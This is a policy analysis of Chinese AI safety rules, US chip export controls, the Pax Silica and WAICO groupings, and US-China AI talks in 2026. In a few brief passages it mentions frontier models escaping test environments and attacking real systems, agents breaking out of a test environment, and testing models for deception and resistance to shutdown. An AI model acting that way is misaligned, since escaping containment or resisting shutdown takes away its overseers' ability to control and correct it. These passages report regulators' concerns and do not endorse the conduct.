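Optimists start with Chinese leaders' public statements. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects those most often cited. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that reckless competition over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humans must be able to press a stop button. A Communist Party plenum in 2024 listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose the quotations to show that a deal is possible, so the memo contains no evidence on the other side.

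Beijing gives up nothing by making most of these statements. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", for the UN to take the main role and for all countries to act together, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A government can call for these things without slowing any laboratory's work.

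Remarks by regulators are better evidence, because regulators would write the binding rules. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. TC260 included the same danger in 3.0 two weeks later, and officials could address it in the planned mandatory standard on agents.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes a statement that the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed with leading Western researchers in London in April 2026. The signatories warned that on current trends, groups with little technical skill could obtain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They asked governments to cooperate against this and against biological misuse, but Yao, though influential, is not a regulator.

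Sceptics point out that the state mostly enforces control of content. They can also point to how senior officials rank the dangers of AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that lists six risks. The first is political security, where he feared that hostile forces would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition. The others, in order, are cyberattacks, leaks, foreign technology controls, disruption to social governance and changes in warfare. The list does not include loss of human control over AI.

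Version 3.0 of TC260's framework mentions risks to human survival but calls promoting innovation the first priority. It lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk, and OhmyNews found that its criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. If the club required only "AI safety", Beijing could fairly claim to have met the condition by its own definition while doing little about the dangers the club was set up to prevent. The condition would therefore have to name the dangerous capabilities it covers.

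This suggests which rules will get staff and money. The only AI safety document that TC260 has clearly turned from technical guidance into a national standard, which took about a year, is mainly about content. Nothing comparable has happened yet with thresholds for biological or cyber capabilities. The concern about catastrophe may still be sincere, since governments routinely worry about several things at once and a security minister can be expected to put political security first.

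Outsiders also know little about enforcement. The CAC publishes lists of registered services, but not their security assessments, and it doesn't routinely explain why an application failed. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that regular professional testing of safety guardrails, among other things, was still missing, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state-linked institute behind the Chinese companies' voluntary pledges, describes defences for AI as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult. In the same CNR report, an official from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, but without published results, outsiders can't tell how often the third-party and spot checks happen.

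It is also unclear who would stop a dangerous model before release. The CAC controls registration, but the industry ministry and the planning agency also have a say in AI policy, and all three had to sign the May policy on agents. No Chinese law seems to make one body responsible for assessing frontier models for catastrophic risk and halting their development. This may matter less in an emergency than it would elsewhere, since Chinese authorities can stop a company without a specific statute. The lack of such a body would affect a club mainly in ordinary times, when other members need someone to send test results to and someone to answer for a breach.

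The sceptics have the better case about the rules now in force. The optimists may be right about where the rules are heading, because concern with loss of control has grown in each version of the framework and has reached the people who draft mandatory standards. The agent standard should give some indication of that direction. If the final text requires developers to test for deception and resistance to shutdown, and bars release when a model fails, China will have a binding rule on catastrophic risk that US federal law lacks. If it mostly covers identity checks, permissions and illegal content, a club would have little reason to treat it as meeting any of the five conditions.

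## US chip export controls and what they have denied China

US export controls on advanced AI chips depend mostly on where the buyer has its headquarters. None of those five conditions affects whether a Chinese company can buy the chips, so a Chinese developer with excellent safety practices faces the same restrictions as a careless one. The controls are the main example of denial in practice, although Washington writes them alone and then tries to get other governments to follow.

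### Chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing

The simplest controls apply to the chips themselves. Even before the latest changes, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also needed one to supply a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another state under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company could not lawfully avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

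Nvidia, an American company, designs many of these chips, but TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule applies US law to some goods made abroad with American technology. This limits what TSMC and South Korea's Samsung can make for Chinese chip designers. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, added checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). If a designer lacks approval, the factory must presume that the designer's advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise.

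China could also make its own chips, so a second set of controls covers chipmaking equipment. Washington needs the help of the Netherlands and Japan, home to the toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron, because China could buy comparable machines from foreign suppliers if American companies alone stopped selling. ASML's most advanced machines are already under export controls, and the Dutch government requires licences for some of the older ones (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Chipmakers also rely on ASML to maintain their machines, so controls on servicing can slow a factory that already has all its equipment.

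The newest controls cover remote use of chips. A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. For years the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice.

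### From the first controls to the H200 licences

The first rules, in October 2022, limited China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security strengthened them a year later. In between, Nvidia sold China chips such as the H800, which it had designed to fall within the original limits. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to the controls. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its efforts to build its own chip industry.

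In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. It would have required licences worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the specific control on model weights, while the United States still has an elaborate system of controls on chips.

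President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use or reduce the supply available to them. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and eligible chips faced a 25 percent tariff.

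Washington approved far more chips for China than China received. The US government cleared 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records cited in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Yet Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July.

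One reason was that Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. In August it began admitting H200s case by case, but companies had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping its licensed chips to China without explaining why.

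### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Data centres that were already serving them had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

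The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates the threshold with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it with about 330 more advanced Nvidia chips. These counts imply about 16,000 and 36,000 units per chip respectively, so VOA must mean newer chips that are a little over twice as powerful.

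Either number is small for a company training a frontier model. Tencent had reportedly rented 100,000 chips from Oracle before Oracle dropped the deal in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*, a Russian report on the company's results. If those were H100s, the deal was more than 130 times the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't get around the limit by splitting a large cluster on paper. A Chinese company might still rent several hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training one large model but could be enough for running models or small experiments.

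The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia can therefore improve its treatment by policing its data centres, but China has no similar option.

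The rule's legal basis and political support are uncertain. The Commerce Department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and WilmerHale took this as a sign that the department thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule in court could make the same argument. The department also announced, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale saw this unusual statement as evidence of a split within the administration.

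### What allies stand to lose

Congress may soon put more pressure on allies. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, which had yet to pass. One of them, the Match Act, would give American officials 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade allies to match US controls on chipmaking tools. If they failed, the US would impose the controls on foreign toolmakers itself.

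The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government wanted to stop the Match Act from passing. ASML expected to make about 20 percent of its 2026 sales in China, down from 29.1 percent in 2025, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of the American policy. Late changes softened the bill slightly by letting ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier version would have banned the work.

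The controls fail Nordhaus's test that excluding outsiders should cost members little. The Dutch still require licenses to export some machines, so they accept part of the policy. But other middle powers would not be eager to join a group that has to threaten its own members to make them comply.

### Signs that the controls hurt

Chinese executives say they are short of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He also expected Tencent's next model to take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, another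 Chinese developer, warned that its main releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months.

These statements are useful, but executives whose models are late have an incentive to blame US export controls rather than their own engineers. Tencent's account has also changed. In August 2025 it said it had enough chips to train models for several years. The delay at Z.ai is stronger evidence than the forecasts because it has already happened, though developers miss deadlines for many reasons.

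The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the new rule removed all of that third, China would have two-thirds of the compute it would otherwise have had. That would set it back by a little over half a year, assuming its total would have doubled every year. The real effect would be smaller if some data centres got licences or evaded the rule, or if Chinese factories made up part of the difference.

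Chinese chipmakers don't seem able to meet the country's demand for AI chips yet. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, but people familiar with these plans told reporters that domestic production couldn't keep pace with demand. This is fairly good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence of the effect of American controls alone, because Beijing was keeping out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington had been willing to sell.

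### Signs that China keeps up anyway

The best-known evidence against the controls is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a common index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average since 2023. Some American officials had hoped for a lead of several years.

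A lag of this kind measures how much later the best Chinese model reaches a score that an American model has already reached. A shortage of chips might first limit things the lag doesn't measure, such as how many copies of the model China can run, how many experiments its researchers can run, or how many customers its companies can serve. The lag also covers only the subjects tested, and it may differ between hacking and biology. If American companies don't release their strongest models, comparing released models makes China look closer than it is.

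One way Chinese developers can keep up with fewer chips is to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, far fewer than many people had assumed such a model needed. But American companies can copy efficient methods and use them on more chips.

Developers can also train a model on answers from a stronger one, which is called distillation. American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this with their models. Chip controls don't prevent it, and a developer that relies on it may look closer to the frontier than it would be if it had to make the advances itself.

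Chinese developers also appear to have used chips that the controls should have kept from them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns can't show where the chips were. Someone may have smuggled them into China, or the developers may have rented them abroad when the law on renting was unsettled. The remedy for smuggling is better enforcement, while the remedy for renting is something like the November rule.

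China's effort to make its own chips will matter most in the long run. Lau expected domestic chips to handle inference (running finished models) and thought the new restrictions would speed up the domestic industry. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made a similar argument about chipmaking tools. Both men have an interest, since Lau's company, Tencent, backs a Chinese chipmaker and ASML wants to keep selling to China. Still, billions of yuan that Chinese companies had set aside for Nvidia may now go to its Chinese rivals, and part of that money will pay for better chips.

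### Nobody can see China without the controls

None of this evidence can establish what the controls achieved, because there is no way to observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy chips since 2022. Without controls, the seven-month lag might have been two months, in which case the controls gained the United States five months. It might also have been seven months anyway, because American companies had more money and an earlier start. Scarcity could even have shortened the gap by making Chinese developers more efficient, although it would be odd if having fewer chips helped them overall.

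It will be hard to measure the effect of the November rule by comparing Chinese models released before and after it. Nvidia confirmed the end of its licensed sales to China the day after the department released the rule, while Beijing was still restricting imports. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the rule, the end of Nvidia's sales or Beijing's restrictions were responsible. If they don't, that may only be because developers had stockpiled chips or had already partly trained the next generation of models.

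The controls appear to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but not to have kept them far from the frontier. Supporters can fairly reply that the controls had large gaps until recently, though critics can answer that Washington has been closing gaps since 2023 and Chinese companies have kept finding new ones.

### Denial and catastrophic risk

Denying China chips could lower catastrophic risk by limiting the number of frontier developers, since each one is another place where someone might steal a dangerous model or lose control of it. The pace of Chinese developers matters particularly because the leading ones publish their weights. If an American company discovers that its closed model can help with a biological attack, and a Chinese open-weight model reaches the same level seven months later, the rest of the world has seven months to prepare. A longer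 lag would give it more time and might also let American companies slow down, though the controls don't require them to.

The government wrote the controls to address deliberate misuse by hostile states, not accidents. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the November rule with examples such as developing weapons of mass destruction, conducting cyber-espionage and spreading disinformation. American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford without testing any of their models. Restrictions on China would not have stopped the American developer's agents from breaking out of their test environment.

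Even when the United States was willing to sell chips to China, it set no conditions on AI safety. Its conditions for H200 sales protected American supply, raised revenue and screened customers. They required laboratory tests of the chips but did not require buyers to test the models they would train on them. A licence could also have required a buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to publish the thresholds at which it would stop.

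China might have refused. It left about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong even though the sale came with no safety conditions, which suggests that its government values independence from American suppliers more than H200s. Chinese companies clearly feel differently, given how much they were prepared to spend on Nvidia chips. A club might get a better response by offering newer chips, or a promise of supply that a later US president couldn't easily withdraw.

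Access to advanced chips is the most concrete benefit that a club with conditional admission could offer China, but the US has published no safety conditions that China could meet to have the controls lifted. As things stand, the controls therefore act like a penalty that continues after a state joins. Trump suggested in November that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Access would then depend on the chip's age, which would give China no reason to change how it develops AI.

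On the other hand, the controls give Washington something to trade, since China would have no reason to make concessions for chips it could buy freely. This depends on Washington being willing to trade the chips while China still wants them. Congress may make such a trade harder by passing the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As Eastland describes it, the ban would apply whatever China did about safety.

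Denying China chips may also make its AI harder to monitor. When Chinese developers rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, the foreign operator knows which company is renting them, and the Malaysian government has said it will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington can press both the operator and the government for information. If the developers move this work to Chinese chips in data centres in China, negotiators of a future safety agreement will first have to persuade Beijing to give outsiders access to information they could already partly get.

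## Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States sets its chip controls alone, but since December 2025 it has also been recruiting partners for Pax Silica, a group that deals with AI supply chains. In July 2026 China founded its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Neither is an AI safety club, because neither seems to require its members to do anything about safety. But both groups show how other governments respond when the leading AI powers compete for their support.

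### How Pax Silica grew

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the Washington meeting but did not sign at first. In the declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, the signatories promised to keep the AI industry supplied and to respond together to unfair trade practices such as dumping. They also wanted to depend less on suppliers that could exploit that dependence. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China.

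India signed Pax Silica in February 2026, and ten more countries followed at a second summit on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy. The European Commission signed for the EU the same day. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Germany and Norway as members, but also Qatar, Argentina and Kazakhstan. By October, Pax Silica had 25 signatories.

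The benefits of joining Pax Silica are mostly commercial. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, has also announced Pax Pass, a scheme that would speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama. Membership doesn't guarantee access to advanced chips. Singapore was a founding member, but the American chip rule of November 2026 still requires a licence for advanced chips going there.

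At the June summit, 35 governments, including Pax Silica members and at least ten others, also signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Helberg told the summit that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict.

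The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Ten states signed it: the seven that founded Pax Silica, plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In the State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agreed that they should jointly protect sensitive technology, including the software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications networks. The State Department proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

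Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed in San Francisco. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands did not, and the Dutch absence matters most because ASML's chipmaking machines are probably the most valuable technology any European member could help protect. No government seems to have explained its absence, so it is unclear whether the Dutch decision is connected to the Dutch campaign against the Match Act. Some governments may sign later.

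### What the Shanghai agreement sets up

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day, Xi Jinping called the organization an answer to the developing countries of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

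Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through much of the WAICO agreement article by article. The organization's purposes are to develop AI for everyone's benefit, expand cooperation on fair terms, give poorer countries better access to the technology and address its risks collectively. WAICO will match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build expertise, align their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. It covers only civilian AI.

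Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no criteria for admission. The members sit on a Council, which approves applications and decides by consensus. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 37 members, for example, 25 would have to attend, and 17 votes could then carry a decision. Neither China nor the United States, if it joined, would have a veto. Trager and colleagues thought powerful states might stay out of a body that gave them no extra influence.

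The agreement takes effect once three states ratify it. Magliveras worried that WAICO might start work with only those three, and that two members could then hold a meeting and make decisions. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the UN's Universal Postal Union. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if it doesn't distort the organisation's purposes, so AI developers could help pay for the body that aligns their standards. A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

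The World AI Cooperation Organization's founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Pakistan, Indonesia and Serbia. Belarus and four Central Asian states, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, also signed, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Vietnam, Iran, Georgia, Tanzania, Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Dominica signed at the end of July. Their signatures brought the total to 37. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan were not among the founders.

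### What the texts require on safety

China's domestic rules come close to meeting some of the five conditions a safety club might set, such as incident reporting. The texts of Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization contain much less that would meet those conditions.

| Text | Signatories | Main commitment | Closest thing to a safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 by October 2026 | Secure supply chains and fair markets | Protecting sensitive technology from undue access |
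| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Growth over strict regulation | None reported |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 37 by the end of July | Cooperation and wider access to AI | A general purpose of addressing AI risks together |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | A shared view of what to protect | Guarding technology against theft and misuse |

The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to the condition on model weights. Its definition of sensitive technology covers software and knowledge whose theft would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military advantage. That would fit the weights of a frontier model, although the signatories did not mention weights. The definition also covers technology whose misuse could seriously threaten national security, which a government could read as including a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

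But the signatories only declared a common understanding. They did not promise to test models, set thresholds, audit developers or report incidents. The working group on security and resilience could take up any of these, though the State Department has published little more than the group's title. A government that has publicly favoured growth over strict regulation in the AI Opportunity Statement may find it awkward to propose mandatory tests, but the statement's commitments are only symbolic and wouldn't stop a determined government.

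Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO makes safety one of its official purposes. At the signing conference, Xi also called for AI to remain under human control. But addressing risks is the organisation's task, and Magliveras describes no duty on members to test models, stop a release or report an accident. He doesn't discuss every article, so he may have omitted a minor duty, but a lawyer writing about AI regulation is very unlikely to have left out a testing regime.

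WAICO might still become useful for safety. It is meant to align technical standards, which could spread Chinese rules to dozens of countries, and Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. If China put tests for loss of control into its planned national standard on AI agents, WAICO would be an obvious way to promote them abroad. But it could just as easily promote rules about content. Its support for open-source AI could also raise the risk of misuse if it helps dangerous open-weight models spread before developers have tested them properly.

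Pax Silica includes the United States and WAICO includes China, but neither group currently gives any leading AI developer in either country a reason to be more careful.

Pax Silica is closer to a denial club than to one with conditional admission. It has published no safety conditions that China could meet to join, and one of its aims is to push members toward coordinated export controls. But the club is loose, because its framework isn't binding and the San Francisco signatories spoke of enforcing their "respective policies" rather than a common one. WAICO admits states without safety conditions, so we can't infer from China's membership whether it would accept such conditions from others.

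### The letter telling partners to choose

Washington soon stopped tolerating partners that joined both groups. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. As Reuters reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (AsiaOne, 2026), the letter warned that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The officials who drafted it did not mention China, but one told Reuters that the point was that countries "can't have it both ways". They described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

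Reuters also reported that the United States hoped to starve China of resources in the race to build the most sophisticated AI. That goal concerns who wins the race, and the reported passages of the letter do not mention how anyone develops AI. A country could stay in Pax Silica with careless AI developers, but would have to leave if it joined WAICO, even to work on safety.

It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter, and no one seems to have publicly confirmed that it did. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department refused to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. The leak may have had much the same effect as sending the letter, since every government on the list could read the warning in the news.

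Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, saw the letter as an attempt to make up for the framework not being binding. This is plausible, but it would be an odd way to do it, because a state that had signed a non-binding declaration about supply chains would learn afterwards that its signature also limited which organisations it could join.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later.

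*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan doesn't produce the core technology for its AI plans, but it does have critical minerals. *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (Alimzhanov, 2026) attributes the American group's appeal to the signal that joining sends to investors. The Shanghai conference gave Kazakhstan a prominent place. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. He told the conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

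Joining both groups was the obvious choice for Kazakhstan while membership required almost nothing. Neither group asked it to accept inspectors, slow down a developer or break off trade with anyone. The letter would make the benefits of Pax Silica depend on leaving WAICO. Kazakhstan would then have to weigh the American investment it might lose against what it would lose by offending China, a neighbour whose president had just given Kazakhstan's president the place of honour.

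Kazakhstan would also have to guess whether Washington meant the threat, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals because China has near-monopolies over some critical minerals and has used them to retaliate in the tariff war. Expelling Kazakhstan might push a possible alternative supplier toward China, which would be a large drawback for the United States by Nordhaus's standard. Washington might avoid some of that harm by signing a separate minerals deal with Kazakhstan, but that would also weaken the punishment.

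By October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but more than a dozen other Pax Silica members didn't sign either, so its absence isn't good evidence that Washington had begun to shut it out. Kazakhstan may also be able to avoid choosing publicly between the two. If it hasn't yet ratified the WAICO agreement, it could delay doing so, keeping its signature for Beijing's benefit while telling Washington that it isn't legally a member.

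Kazakhstan's case alone can't show whether the threat worked on other countries. No other Pax Silica member is known to have joined WAICO since the letter leaked, which is what the State Department would have wanted. But no other member had joined in July either, when there was no public threat. Most members probably had little interest in joining. Magliveras expected Western states to stay away anyway, partly because some already had their own rules, such as the EU's AI Act.

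### What other governments wanted

The governments that joined only Pax Silica mostly gave economic reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites more secure supply chains and new openings for European business. News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026) reports that the emphasis at India's signing ceremony was on a pro-innovation approach to AI, but it relies on Helberg's words, so it may reflect what Washington wanted from India more than India's own reasons. Israel hoped to prevent leaks of sensitive knowledge and to depend less on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

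India and the United Arab Emirates had joined Pax Silica and did not sign the WAICO agreement, though both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes China. Five other BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Indonesia and Iran) did sign, and Magliveras notes a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS. Political ties with Beijing evidently don't determine which group a country joins, at least when it hopes to get American technology and investment.

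Most WAICO members' reasons for joining have to be inferred from what China offered. Xi promised 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). WAICO also gives small states a vote in a new international body, while many of the rules that matter to them come from Washington, Brussels or Beijing. Brazil and Indonesia may also have joined because of American suspicion that buyers there divert chips.

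Most governments have joined neither group. The two have about 60 member states between them, and more than a hundred countries remain outside even if every EU country is counted as part of Pax Silica. Some may be waiting to see which group offers more, and others may not consider the subject urgent.

Governments' reasons for joining either group have little to do with safety. Chatham House, the British think tank, concluded that middle powers were putting access to AI ahead of regulating it, partly because they feared losing their place in an economy shaped by the technology. This would be a problem for an AI safety club, because governments can already get investment from one group, or training and a vote from the other, without having to inspect laboratories. A club that asked for inspections would have to offer something better, and chips are the most obvious candidate.

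### Beijing's objection to "exclusive groupings"

The day after the San Francisco signing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The declaration looked more pointed than its wording because Washington issued the new chip rule the same week and the Shenzhen summit was days away.

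The complaint about ideology is weak. Pax Silica includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which are not liberal democracies, and Chatham House describes it as a "coalition of capabilities" based on economic exchange rather than shared values. A government can evidently join without becoming more democratic if it has something the other members need and stays on good terms with Washington.

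Her complaint about exclusivity is fairer. In practice Pax Silica is closed to China, and the draft letter would close it to China's partners as well. By contrast, any state may apply to WAICO, including the United States. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison by a Chinese research institute that emphasises this difference. The institute describes China's approach as open and multilateral, and the American one as based on export controls and small blocs.

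However, Beijing also withholds resources and technology when it suits its interests. It restricted mineral exports during the tariff war, and Reuters reported in August that it was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese AI models. If it imposed them, WAICO's members might have a vote but no access to the best of the technology the organisation was meant to share.

Washington's position is also partly reasonable. Governments that plan to share sensitive technology need to know that their partners won't pass it on, and it could leak through a country that belongs to both groups. But the two texts most relevant here hardly justify a general ban on joining both. The San Francisco Declaration protects particular technologies, and a partner could agree to keep those from China while still attending meetings in Shanghai.

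A general ban could also make safety cooperation harder. Kenya joined the network of AI safety institutes in 2024 and WAICO in 2026, so its officials could carry testing methods from one to the other without handing over any chips. If Washington treated membership of any Chinese-led body as disloyalty, fewer governments would be willing to share methods this way.

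## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

The United States was arranging AI talks with China while American officials were drafting a letter to warn partners away from rival initiatives. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American officials also reported an understanding that humans would stay involved in major military decisions.

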